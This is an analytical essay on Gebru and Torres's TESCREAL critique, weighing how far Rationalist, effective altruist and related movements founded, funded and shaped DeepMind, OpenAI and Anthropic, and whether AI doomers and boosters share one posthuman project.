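# The TESCREAL critique of AGI companies and the AI race

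## What the critique says about AGI companies

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, seven movements that share many members and hopes for technology. Gebru and Torres argue that this "bundle" set off the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ..." (quoted in Hendrix 2025, *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*). The critique concerns the firms whose stated aim is AGI, mainly Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

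Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). After Torres left the evangelical faith of their childhood, transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres reports being an active member of the TESCREAL bundle from 2009 to 2019 and cites a 2023 survey that ranked them the sixth most prolific contributor to the literature on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects). Torres therefore describes longtermist beliefs as someone who used to publish longtermist work, but also as a self-described "ardent apostate", which is a reason to check their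 account against what longtermists themselves have written.

The two make their full case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper they drafted in 2023 and published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Jaiswal (2025), summarizing the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists three kinds of source behind it: texts by leading figures in the push for AGI, investigative reporting on projects and the money that connects them, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These sources can establish who wrote what, who paid whom and who borrowed ideas from whom. They are much weaker evidence of how many people inside a company hold a given view, which would take a survey or many interviews to find out, and weaker still as evidence of what the companies would have done if the movements had never existed.

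### The seven movements

Torres's first long public account, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, appeared in Truthdig in June 2023 and covers the movements roughly in the order they emerged.

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to re-engineer themselves. The Rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, gives as examples indefinitely long lives, new senses such as echolocation, and mathematical skill to rival John von Neumann's.
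- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, with a creed of perpetual progress and self-transformation. It has mostly dissolved into its successors.
- Singularitarianism looks forward to a "Singularity", the moment when technology starts to develop faster than people can comprehend, perhaps because AI systems are improving themselves. Singularitarians think this would be good and want to help it along.
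- Cosmism, in the modern version of the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, foresees people merging with machines, uploading their minds to computers and eventually engineering spacetime itself.
- Rationalism is the community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong, which he founded in 2009. Its members try to reason better, and many of them were arguing about dangerous AI long before most people had heard of the subject. It has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes.
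- Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Some of its early advice was to take a very well-paid job in finance and give the surplus away.
- Longtermism grew out of EA. It is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

Torres is most alarmed by the arithmetic of longtermism. The Truthdig article cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A 1 per cent chance that the future will hold 10⁵² digital lives gives 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, is then worth 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom's own figure, a hundred billion times a billion lives, is too low, since it comes to only 10²⁰.) Anyone who accepts this calculation will struggle to rank any present harm above a minuscule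 reduction in existential risk. Longtermism as defined requires much less, though, because "a key priority" leaves room for others.

Torres explains treating the movements as one thing by comparing them to suburban sprawl, where towns have run together until nobody can find the borders. Jaiswal lists the features that the paper says they share: a common ancestry with overlapping membership, a quasi-religious belief in both paradise and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and the backing of very rich people in technology. Yudkowsky's career is the best single piece of evidence for grouping them. He took part in the early Extropian scene, argued for bringing on the Singularity in 2000, and went on to found the main Rationalist website. That shows continuity among leaders, but it doesn't show that someone who gives a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets wants to engineer spacetime. Oliver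 Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said in 2024 that he had never met a cosmist.

### The argument about the companies

The argument needs two more terms. A doomer thinks AGI is likely to cause human extinction unless people stop it or make it safe. A booster, or accelerationist, thinks it will go well by default and that companies should build it fast. The case against the companies then runs like this:

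1. People from these movements founded, funded and inspired the companies that are racing to build AGI.
2. Doomers and boosters want the same future, a posthuman civilisation spread across space, and differ over the odds of a catastrophe on the way.
3. By presenting the building of AGI as a way of protecting humanity from AGI, companies can build "unscoped" systems, which have no defined set of tasks and conditions of use to test them against, while escaping blame for the harm they do now.
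4. Therefore researchers should stop trying to build AGI and build well-defined, well-scoped systems instead.

The present harms listed in the critique include the energy and other resources that large models consume, the exploitation of workers, and datasets so big that developers neither document nor understand them. Jaiswal reports that, according to the critique, these harms fall hardest on already marginalised groups.

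Torres grants in Truthdig that Microsoft and Google are "of course driven by the profit motive", but calls the TESCREAL bundle the other, "no less integral" part of the picture. The paper also accepts that many people working on AGI do not hold these views, or do not notice how close they are to them. These concessions make the claim that the bundle is a root cause of the AGI race more believable but harder to test. If the hope of profit would have started the race anyway, the movements supplied little more than its vocabulary. Calling them a root cause assumes that without them the race would have begun much later or had a different goal.

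Torres has since put the claim more strongly, writing in the summary of *TESCREAL*, an entry for Oxford University Press, that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". The summary does not mention profit. Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence, complained to Religion News Service that the account leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. He has a point at least on dates, since John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed in 1955 to work towards machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence, some thirty years before the Extropians.

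The recommendation in step 4 depends on some of the other steps more than others. A general system that nobody can test would be just as unsafe if no effective altruist had ever given money to an AI company. Even if the whole history is right, AGI might still be safe and worth having. The history explains why capable people would pursue a goal that Gebru and Torres regard as senseless, and it gives outsiders a reason not to take the companies' talk of protecting humanity at face value.

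### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Torres defines "TESCREAList" in two ways in the same Truthdig article, and the number of people the critique covers depends on which definition is used. Early in the piece, a TESCREAList is "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle", which means at least four of the seven movements. Much further down, the
term covers "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies", a much looser test, and the examples include Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

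One example is Musk, who co-founded OpenAI. His company Neuralink aims to merge brains with AI, which is clearly a transhumanist goal. In 2022 he called a longtermist book by the philosopher William MacAskill "a close match for my philosophy". His talk of a duty to keep "the light of consciousness" going might count as cosmism on a generous reading. Torres's article gives no evidence that he endorses Rationalism, EA or Extropianism. He therefore fits two of the movements, possibly three, so he fails the first test but easily passes the second.

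Altman is harder to classify under the first definition but just as easy under the second. He signed up with Nectome, a company that preserves brains in the hope of uploading them one day, and put $180 million into a longevity start-up. Religion News Service notes that he has also credited Yudkowsky with having "got many of us interested in AGI". That doesn't make Altman a Rationalist, though, and he has questioned the "branding" of longtermism while saying that galaxies are at risk. He clearly endorses one movement and perhaps two, and he has links to at least three.

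Torres does not say what "linked" means, so it is hard to see how the second test would exclude an engineer at one of these companies who once went to an EA meeting out of curiosity. The engineer endorses none of the ideologies and so fails the first test. The second test requires more than one link, and the meeting is a link to EA. But if the speaker talked about AI and future generations, the meeting is also a link to longtermism, and it may be a link to rationalism too, since the organisers probably read LessWrong.

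The strict definition of a TESCREAList requires endorsing at least four of the movements, while the loose one requires only being linked to two. Replacing endorsement with links is a bigger problem than lowering the number. The movements overlap heavily, which is why they are bundled, so someone linked to one is usually linked to another, and requiring two excludes hardly anybody. The loose definition makes it easy to show that AI companies are full of TESCREALists, but this does little to explain why the companies do anything. A claim about motives needs the strict definition, and it is doubtful that even Musk and Altman meet it. Torres could answer that a chief executive may act on two of these ideas without holding the other five. That seems right, but "transhumanist" or "longtermist" would then describe the executive better.

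### The claim of descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres trace the thinking behind AGI through transhumanism to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The first eugenicists, followers of Francis Galton, tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. A second wave arrived in the 1990s with genetic engineering, which promised to improve people within one generation. Gebru and Torres think the TESCREAL bundle exemplifies this second wave. Torres calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics", meaning eugenics that leaves the choice to individuals rather than the state.

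The critics also say that the old attitudes survived. The Truthdig article cites a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s, whose language he apologised for in 2023, and a passage in which he lists "intellectually talented" people being outbred by others as an existential risk. It also cites a former effective altruist's account, in Vox, of a trial scoring system that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120.

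In a June 2023 post on the blog of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied that the TESCREAL label works like a conspiracy theory. They said it lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets and ignores the progressive wing of each. Hughes is himself a progressive transhumanist who wants enhancement to be democratically controlled and open to everyone.

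The charge that the critique is a conspiracy theory seems overstated. A conspiracy theory alleges hidden coordination, but Gebru and Torres rely on published books, public donations and undisputed friendships, and the overlaps they document are real. The complaint that the critique neglects the movements' progressive wings is stronger. Overlapping membership doesn't show that the members agree about politics, and the critique's genealogy is selective because it includes Huxley's eugenics but leaves out the egalitarian transhumanists.

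An idea's ancestry also doesn't settle whether it is true. Galton and Karl Pearson were both eugenicists, but the statistics of correlation they worked out are still sound. Huxley's presidency likewise has no bearing on whether AGI is possible or dangerous. Critics can use an idea's history to decide what to investigate, since people who inherited a habit of ranking others by intelligence may have built it into their plans for a superintelligence. Showing that they did still takes present-day evidence. Bostrom's email and the IQ scores are evidence about particular people and one trial. Whatever a company's founders have read, testers can measure whether its product treats some groups worse than others.

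### How far the label has spread

The word "TESCREAL" caught on before the paper was published. By June 2023, the *Financial Times*, Business Insider and VentureBeat had used or investigated it, and the pro-technology venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Torres's entry for an Oxford reference work took longer, and Religion News Service still described it as forthcoming on 6 May 2026.

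Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, introduced the TESCREAL label to readers of *Crisis*, a Catholic opinion magazine, as the name of a new religion that imitates Catholicism. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, used it to warn technology-policy specialists about a "cult of AI", while admitting that some colleagues find the acronym off-putting. She suggests alternatives, including the writer Adam Becker's "the ideology of technological salvation" and Douglas Rushkoff's "The Mindset".

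The idea also appears without the acronym. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) recommends a book by Bender and Hanna that calls doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin". This support is not quite independent, since Hanna has worked with Gebru at DAIR.

In November 2026, Torres complained that only "a handful of journalists" know about the movement. Two weeks earlier, in *Humor and Dread*, Torres (2026) had announced talks with about fifteen academics and activists on founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute". The institute might also publish Torres's book on the movement, which has been more or less finished since April but can't come out from Bloomsbury until spring 2028.

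## Did DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grow out of these movements?

A company can grow out of a movement in a weak sense or a strong one, and the critique mixes three claims about the AGI companies:

- Contact: the founders knew people in these circles and read what they wrote.
- Contribution: the circles supplied ideas, introductions, money or staff that made a difference to the companies.
- Necessity: without the circles there would be no AGI race, or it would have started much later.

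In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), an essay about Rationalists and effective altruists rather than all seven TESCREAL movements, Torres traces the founders' ties to Yudkowsky and his readers. Torres also calls the two movements "pivotal in founding, funding and inspiring" the companies, and finds it plausible that without the doomers "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now". A year earlier, in Truthdig, Torres had written only that the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind was "partly the result of longtermists". Old posts and guest lists can prove that the founders had ties to these movements. Showing that the movements contributed to the companies requires evidence that something would have gone differently without them, and the claim that there would be no race without them depends on a guess about what would have happened instead.

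### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the aim of building AGI. Legg had the oldest link to the movements. He posted to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2001 to discuss topics including "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". In 2011, a year after DeepMind's founding, he wrote on LessWrong that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century". The remark shows that he shared Yudkowsky's worry, but not that he got it from Yudkowsky.

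DeepMind's first money came through the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that Yudkowsky started in 2006 with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in 2010. According to Salon, Hassabis then followed Thiel back to his mansion and got $1.85 million. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for the biography *The Infinity Machine*, gave a similar account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* (2026). He said that Hassabis caught the attention of Thiel, a keen chess player, by talking about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Hassabis pitched the company at Thiel's house the next day and got about $2 million for half of it. According to a review of the biography on the Substack blog Millicosm, Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel.

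That introduction mattered a great deal. Mallaby says that Hassabis had "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI start-up whose first product was more than a decade away. Mallaby is a biographer who was telling a good story to an audience, so he may have exaggerated. Hassabis was a gifted salesman who had already raised money for a games company, and he might have found another backer in a year or two. Still, Mallaby's is the best-informed outside account, and it suggests that Thiel's investment was close to necessary for DeepMind.

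It is less clear how far the movements shaped Hassabis's goals. He had been set on building AI since his youth, and a LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby's judgement that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd". He did share that crowd's assumption that AI would be safest if a single team built it. He imagined the team as part Manhattan Project and part *Ender's Game*, the science-fiction novel about a gifted boy training on a space station. He now also uses some of the crowd's vocabulary, telling an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) in June 2026 that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity".

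Torres also emphasizes an early investment in DeepMind by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the biggest donors to Rationalist and EA causes. This link between DeepMind and the movements is real but small. By Tallinn's own account, his fund missed the company's first funding round, joined the next two and ended up with a stake of about 1 per cent.

Thiel is harder to classify. He co-founded the summit, and Gebru recalls in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) that an acquaintance once told her about a keynote he gave at an EA conference, urging people to work on AI. But the LessWrong *Book review* reports that by late 2012 he had stopped investing in DeepMind because he thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream. That seems more like the decision of a contrarian investor than of a believer. Facebook and Musk both tried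 to buy DeepMind, but Google bought it in early 2014 for about $650 million, after which it no longer needed the movements' money.

The evidence indicates that DeepMind had contact with singularitarians and received help from them, and there is a fair case that the company would not have started in 2010 without the summit. But EA was only about a year old then, and Torres dates the word "longtermism" to 2017.

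### OpenAI

The best-known evidence about OpenAI is a post Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023. He said Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. The Spectator's *Sam Alton* repeats the word "critical" from this post, so it isn't independent evidence.

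Torres concedes that Altman was partly trolling. Yudkowsky wants AGI research stopped, so being credited with starting it would probably annoy him. But Altman had no obvious reason to invent Yudkowsky's influence, and an earlier blog post also suggests that such ideas influenced him. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

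Altman may have meant quite literally that one blogger was "critical" to the decision to start OpenAI. He has since said that "we got very close to not starting OpenAI" and that the decision was "coin flippy" throughout 2015, as Barchart reports. AGI seemed a pipe dream to him, and DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead. A modest influence can settle a decision that close, but the several other influences of the same size were then critical too.

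OpenAI came partly from Musk's rivalry with Google. As Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations, Musk described his plan to save humanity by settling Mars, and Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow him. After a long silence, Musk said that he wanted to work on AI too. He tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk lacked the computing power. In 2015 Altman proposed to Musk a rival to Google that would be open and more virtuous. Emails released in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI fit this account. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that, since people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first.

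Musk's rivalry with Google is hard to separate from the movements' ideas. He fell out with Google's co-founder Larry Page partly because Page thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had spread that worry, and Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. He resented losing DeepMind, but he also thought it mattered who owned it, for reasons he took partly from Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

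Money from the movements came later. Musk and Thiel backed OpenAI at its launch, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of EA causes, granted it $30 million. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI says its non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the grant was roughly a fifth of all donations. That was a large share for a young charity, but OpenAI had already existed for over a year, and Open Philanthropy was buying influence over it. Microsoft's $13 billion investment was more than 400 times the size of the grant.

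OpenAI's staff came from more than one background. Altman told Bloomberg that AGI was so far from the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him. According to Fortune (2025), he "stalked" Ilya Sutskever to persuade him to join. Sutskever, who became chief scientist, was a prominent researcher in mainstream deep learning at Google. Dario Amodei, whom Torres describes as an effective altruist, joined soon afterwards. Karen Hao's history of the company, *Empire of AI* (2025), gives Amodei and his close colleagues a leading role in building GPT-2 and GPT-3. He is also listed last, usually the senior author's position, on OpenAI's 2020 paper on "scaling laws", formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more data and computing power.

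The scaling laws paper showed any company with enough money how to spend it on AI, and it may have sped up the race more than all the movements' grants. It is unclear whether the paper counts as a contribution from EA. Some of Amodei's colleagues have said they joined OpenAI because they wanted AI to go well, which suggests that EA helped bring them there. But physicists commonly look for scaling laws for reasons unrelated to EA, and most people who have since used the formulas had no interest in EA.

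By 2024 the movements' influence on OpenAI had weakened. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months. The company continued to build AI after they left. The evidence suggests that OpenAI had contact with the movements and took many ideas from them, but fear of Google might have been enough by itself to lead to the company's founding.

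### Anthropic

The critique is strongest on Anthropic, which Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and contributed $25 million of it, according to Torres. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, then EA's other major source of money, did not take part in that round, though people often say it did. It later bought about $500 million of non-voting shares in a second round of $580 million.

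Gebru said at the Truthdig event that Anthropic "got hundreds of millions of dollars from Effective Altruism". The amount is right, but the money came from rich supporters of effective altruism (EA) who wanted a stake in return, which isn't quite the same as coming from the movement. Many of Anthropic's early staff were also effective altruists, and according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Salon, "no major AI lab embodies the EA ethos as fully as Anthropic".

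Tallinn thinks Anthropic would exist without this money. He says that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds and that Anthropic could have gone to venture capitalists, perhaps at a better valuation. He thinks the founders turned to investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. He has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic would exist anyway, and this is easier to believe now than it would have been in 2021, before ChatGPT showed how much a chatbot could earn. But the founders had just built GPT-3, and it is hard to imagine every investor turning them down.

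Tallinn acknowledges that having "aligned" investors may have helped Anthropic recruit. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written for LessWrong since its early days, declined a chance to invest partly because he didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans. Tallinn hesitated for the same reason and talked it over with Yudkowsky before investing. Both men evidently thought their approval would help Anthropic, apart from their money. A young engineer who feared AGI might well have decided not to help build it if everyone she trusted on the subject had refused to fund it.

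Anthropic's founders have since distanced themselves somewhat from EA. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. But people from the movement still join the company. Karnofsky, who is married to her, now works there. Late in 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Where people worked before is stronger evidence than what they call themselves, and by that measure contact and contribution are beyond dispute for Anthropic.

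Some people inside the movements accept most of this history. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Habryka explained why his organisation was closing a Berkeley workspace for Rationalists, effective altruists and people working on existential risk. One reason was his belief that these communities had played a "pretty substantial role" in founding all three companies. He suspected that the communities had sped up AI a good deal, and he thought he would feel better about a world in which none of the companies existed, though he was quite uncertain. Such an admission deserves more weight than an accusation because it goes against the speaker's interests, but slightly less than it first seems to, because people who believe that their small community will decide the future of humanity may overestimate what it has already done.

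### Would there have been a race without them?

The best argument that these movements were necessary is that each company led to the next. DeepMind found its first investor through the Singularity Summit and had no other in sight. Musk and Altman set up OpenAI to compete with Google, which had bought DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Without the summit, all three companies might never have existed.

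But every link has to hold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 70 per cent chance that DeepMind would have failed without the movements, a 70 per cent chance that OpenAI would then never have started, and a 70 per cent chance that nobody else would have begun a race by now. The chance of no race is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. For Torres's "probably" to be right, that chance must be above one half, so each link needs a probability of about 80 per cent if all three are equally likely.

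The last link looks the weakest, because governments and companies have wanted something like AGI for a long time. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at general advances in AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traces that programme to hopes for new weapons and business opportunities, and to fear of Japanese competition. The programme failed, but it did not depend on Yudkowsky's ideas. When deep learning began to work in the 2010s, the same motives remained and the technology was much better.

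Wanting useful AI, however, is different from wanting AGI, as Mark Zuckerberg's attempt to buy DeepMind illustrates. Over dinner he told Hassabis that AI was amazing and would be central to Facebook. Hassabis tested him by bringing up augmented reality and 3-D printing. Zuckerberg found those amazing too, and Hassabis decided that he didn't mean what he had said about AI. In 2013 a big company could be very keen on AI without planning to build AGI. Few people did plan to build it, and an unusual number of them had met at the same conferences. This is the best point in Torres's favour, and it suggests that the movements' main contribution was the goal of building AGI.

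Some companies adopted the goal of building AGI later, without having grown out of these movements. In January 2024 Zuckerberg said that Meta would have to build general intelligence to make the products it wanted. Liang Wenfeng, who built the Chinese developer DeepSeek with profits from his hedge fund, has told interviewers that the company is pursuing AGI in large part out of curiosity. Amazon runs a laboratory with AGI in its name, but it has also put billions into Anthropic, so it is a poor example of a company independent of the movements. These later entrants show that the race no longer needs Rationalists or effective altruists to keep it going. But because they all joined after others had started it, they can't show that it would have started without those movements.

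Profit and rivalry explain most of what happened after ChatGPT. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, OpenAI rushed out the chatbot in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." The AI Now Institute treats AGI mainly as a sales pitch that keeps investors paying for ever larger models. It cites an agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, a definition unrelated to cosmism. Even so, the institute thinks that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. The rumour fits that view, since it could have worried OpenAI only if Anthropic, which effective altruists had funded, was already a serious competitor.

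Anthropic's early funding was small compared with the sums now involved. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company's public offering in November 2026 raised about $81 billion. Its first round, $124 million, was about 0.15 per cent of that. Before the offering, Anthropic had raised a total of $141 billion, by the count of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The first round and FTX's $500 million together make up about 0.44 per cent of that total. Anthropic has also committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*), more than any charitable movement could pay.

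These percentages don't show how much the early funding mattered. Thiel's $2 million would be negligible in DeepMind's budget today, but in 2010 the company would not have existed without it. Early backers also help choose a company's leaders, who can stay in charge after the early money is spent. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the offering, still names Dario and Daniela Amodei as chief executive and president. Mowshowitz concludes from it that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. The founders whom effective altruists backed in 2021 will therefore decide how to spend the company's capital, even though new shareholders have supplied nearly all of it.

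How they will use that control is less certain. Mowshowitz also finds that the prospectus barely mentions existential risk, and that Anthropic presents itself as a normal company as much as possible. The founders' beliefs may still guide the company, but it faces the same commercial pressure as its competitors.

Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. His LessWrong reviewer isn't convinced, and points out that much of Mallaby's own analysis describes Altman and Musk triggering a race for reasons that seem unrelated to China. Both could be right if the movements made an inevitable race start earlier. Companies with Google's money and computers would probably have aimed at general systems once language models began to work well, regardless of what people wrote on mailing lists in 2001. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, that might have taken several more years. Habryka admits to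 roughly that kind of head start, which would make the movements an important cause of the race as it actually happened but falls well short of showing that there would be no race without them.

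## Do doomers and boosters share one project?

Torres thinks that doomers and boosters, who have a common origin, still want the same posthuman future. At Truthdig's 2023 event with Gebru, Torres said the two camps differ mainly in how likely they think it is that AGI "is going to kill everybody".

In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, Torres imagines a five-foot-square map of ideologies on which EA and accelerationism lie about an inch apart. Both are about three feet from AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased algorithms. Torres calls the quarrel between the two camps a "family dispute", while admitting that their differences are "not trivial", since doomers want governments to regulate AGI and most accelerationists are libertarians who trust competition.

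Sharing a project could mean making the same assumptions about what AI can do, hoping for the same future, or wanting the same thing done now. People can easily do one of these without the others.

### What they think AI can do

Brennan, replying to Torres in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024, accepts much of the claim that doomers and boosters share one project. Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree on little, but Brennan thinks their dispute rests on shared assumptions: human minds aren't unique, the future will soon get very strange, AI will do much to shape it, and intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares outsiders to a medieval peasant hearing about American politics, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and the freedom to criticize those in charge. "Liberal democracy" is a useful name for what the two parties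 share, and Brennan thinks "TESCREAL" can help confused outsiders in the same way.

Doomers and boosters may share less than the TESCREAL critique suggests. Yudkowsky thinks that an AGI built under anything like present conditions would kill "literally everyone on Earth", because nobody knows how to give it the right goals. Andreessen wrote in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". Both expect AI to be enormously powerful, but they disagree about what sort of thing it is, which is largely why their estimates of the danger differ so much.

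The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to the belief in AI's power itself. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) describes a Senate forum in late 2023 where Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", roughly the probability that AI will kill us all. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna call p(doom) "the wrong metric and the wrong framing" because they think frightening stories advertise the technology and distract people from what it already does. Their examples include the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to footage of a thief.

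On KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said that both camps present AI as imminent and inevitable, "with just a different twist at the end". Most of them do present it as imminent, but those who campaign for a ban don't present it as inevitable, since a ban would then be pointless. Hanna added that the two camps are often the same people, and gave the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, one of which has everyone dying. Hanna said Kokotajlo works at OpenAI, but he had left the company in 2024.

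The hostile review *"The AI Con" Con* complains that the picture of AI in Bender and Hanna's book would have been accurate in 2020. They finished writing in late 2024, and AI has advanced so much since then that their doubts about its power are now the weakest part of their case. But their suspicion that fear helps to sell AI doesn't depend on those doubts, because a company can profit from exaggerating a real danger.

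Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, show that people can take the danger seriously without coming from the TESCREAL movements. Both raised the alarm publicly in 2023 after seeing how fast language models were improving, and Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. They probably picked up some arguments from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had been making them for years, but accepting an argument about risk doesn't require sharing transhumanist goals such as brain uploading.

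### The future they want

Torres has better evidence that the two camps share ideals, at least among their leading figures. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many deaths he would accept to prevent AGI, he answered that enough people must survive to repopulate the Earth, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Andreessen, whom Truthdig also quotes, hopes AI will help with everything "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel". He writes in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "we are not Utopians", but he looks forward to a population of 50 billion or more and to settling other planets.

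Altman has written of a future in which humanity flourishes to a degree "probably impossible for any of us to fully visualize yet". His 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* focuses more on ordinary life. He thinks space colonisation might begin within a year of solving high-energy physics, but that people in the 2030s will still "love their families, express their creativity, play games, and swim in lakes".

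Some doomers admit the resemblance. Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. When someone asked on Twitter whether there was a kind of effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", that made exceptions for things like nuclear and biological weapons, he replied that "the term for that kind of e/acc is 'doomer'". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in Altman's absence, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI.

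E/acc and longtermism also have different philosophical goals. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who started e/acc, wants civilisation to capture and use as much energy as possible, which he believes the laws of thermodynamics favour. Longtermists, as Torres describes them, want as much value as possible, such as happy experiences. Torres suggests that using more energy might be the best way to produce more value, but energy use could also grow without producing value. A galaxy of unconscious machines burning through stars would meet the energy goal but be worthless to Bostrom, who counts the replacement of people by machines without consciousness as an existential catastrophe. However, Verdon also says that losing consciousness from the universe would be the worst outcome, so he and Bostrom may be closer than their theories are.

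Hinton, by contrast, said in August 2025 that living forever would be "a big mistake", and asked whether people wanted the world run by "200-year-old white men". He hopes superintelligent machines will care for people as a mother cares for her baby. This ideal is strange, but it leaves people human. Bengio has written about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he doesn't rule it out, but he also wants the public to have "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future". His view is about who should choose the future, and it allows the public to choose a fairly ordinary one.

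Brennan's main complaint is that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. The complaint holds for Hinton and for the effective altruists who worry about AI but have no wish for posthumans. It has much less force against what Torres says about Yudkowsky and Andreessen, who both want to reach the stars. The comparison with liberal democracy also helps Torres more than Brennan seems to notice. A monarchist could truthfully say that Republicans and Democrats all support democracy, and would have good reason to care, and someone who finds the posthuman future repellent is in the same position.

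### Whether the ideal changes their priorities

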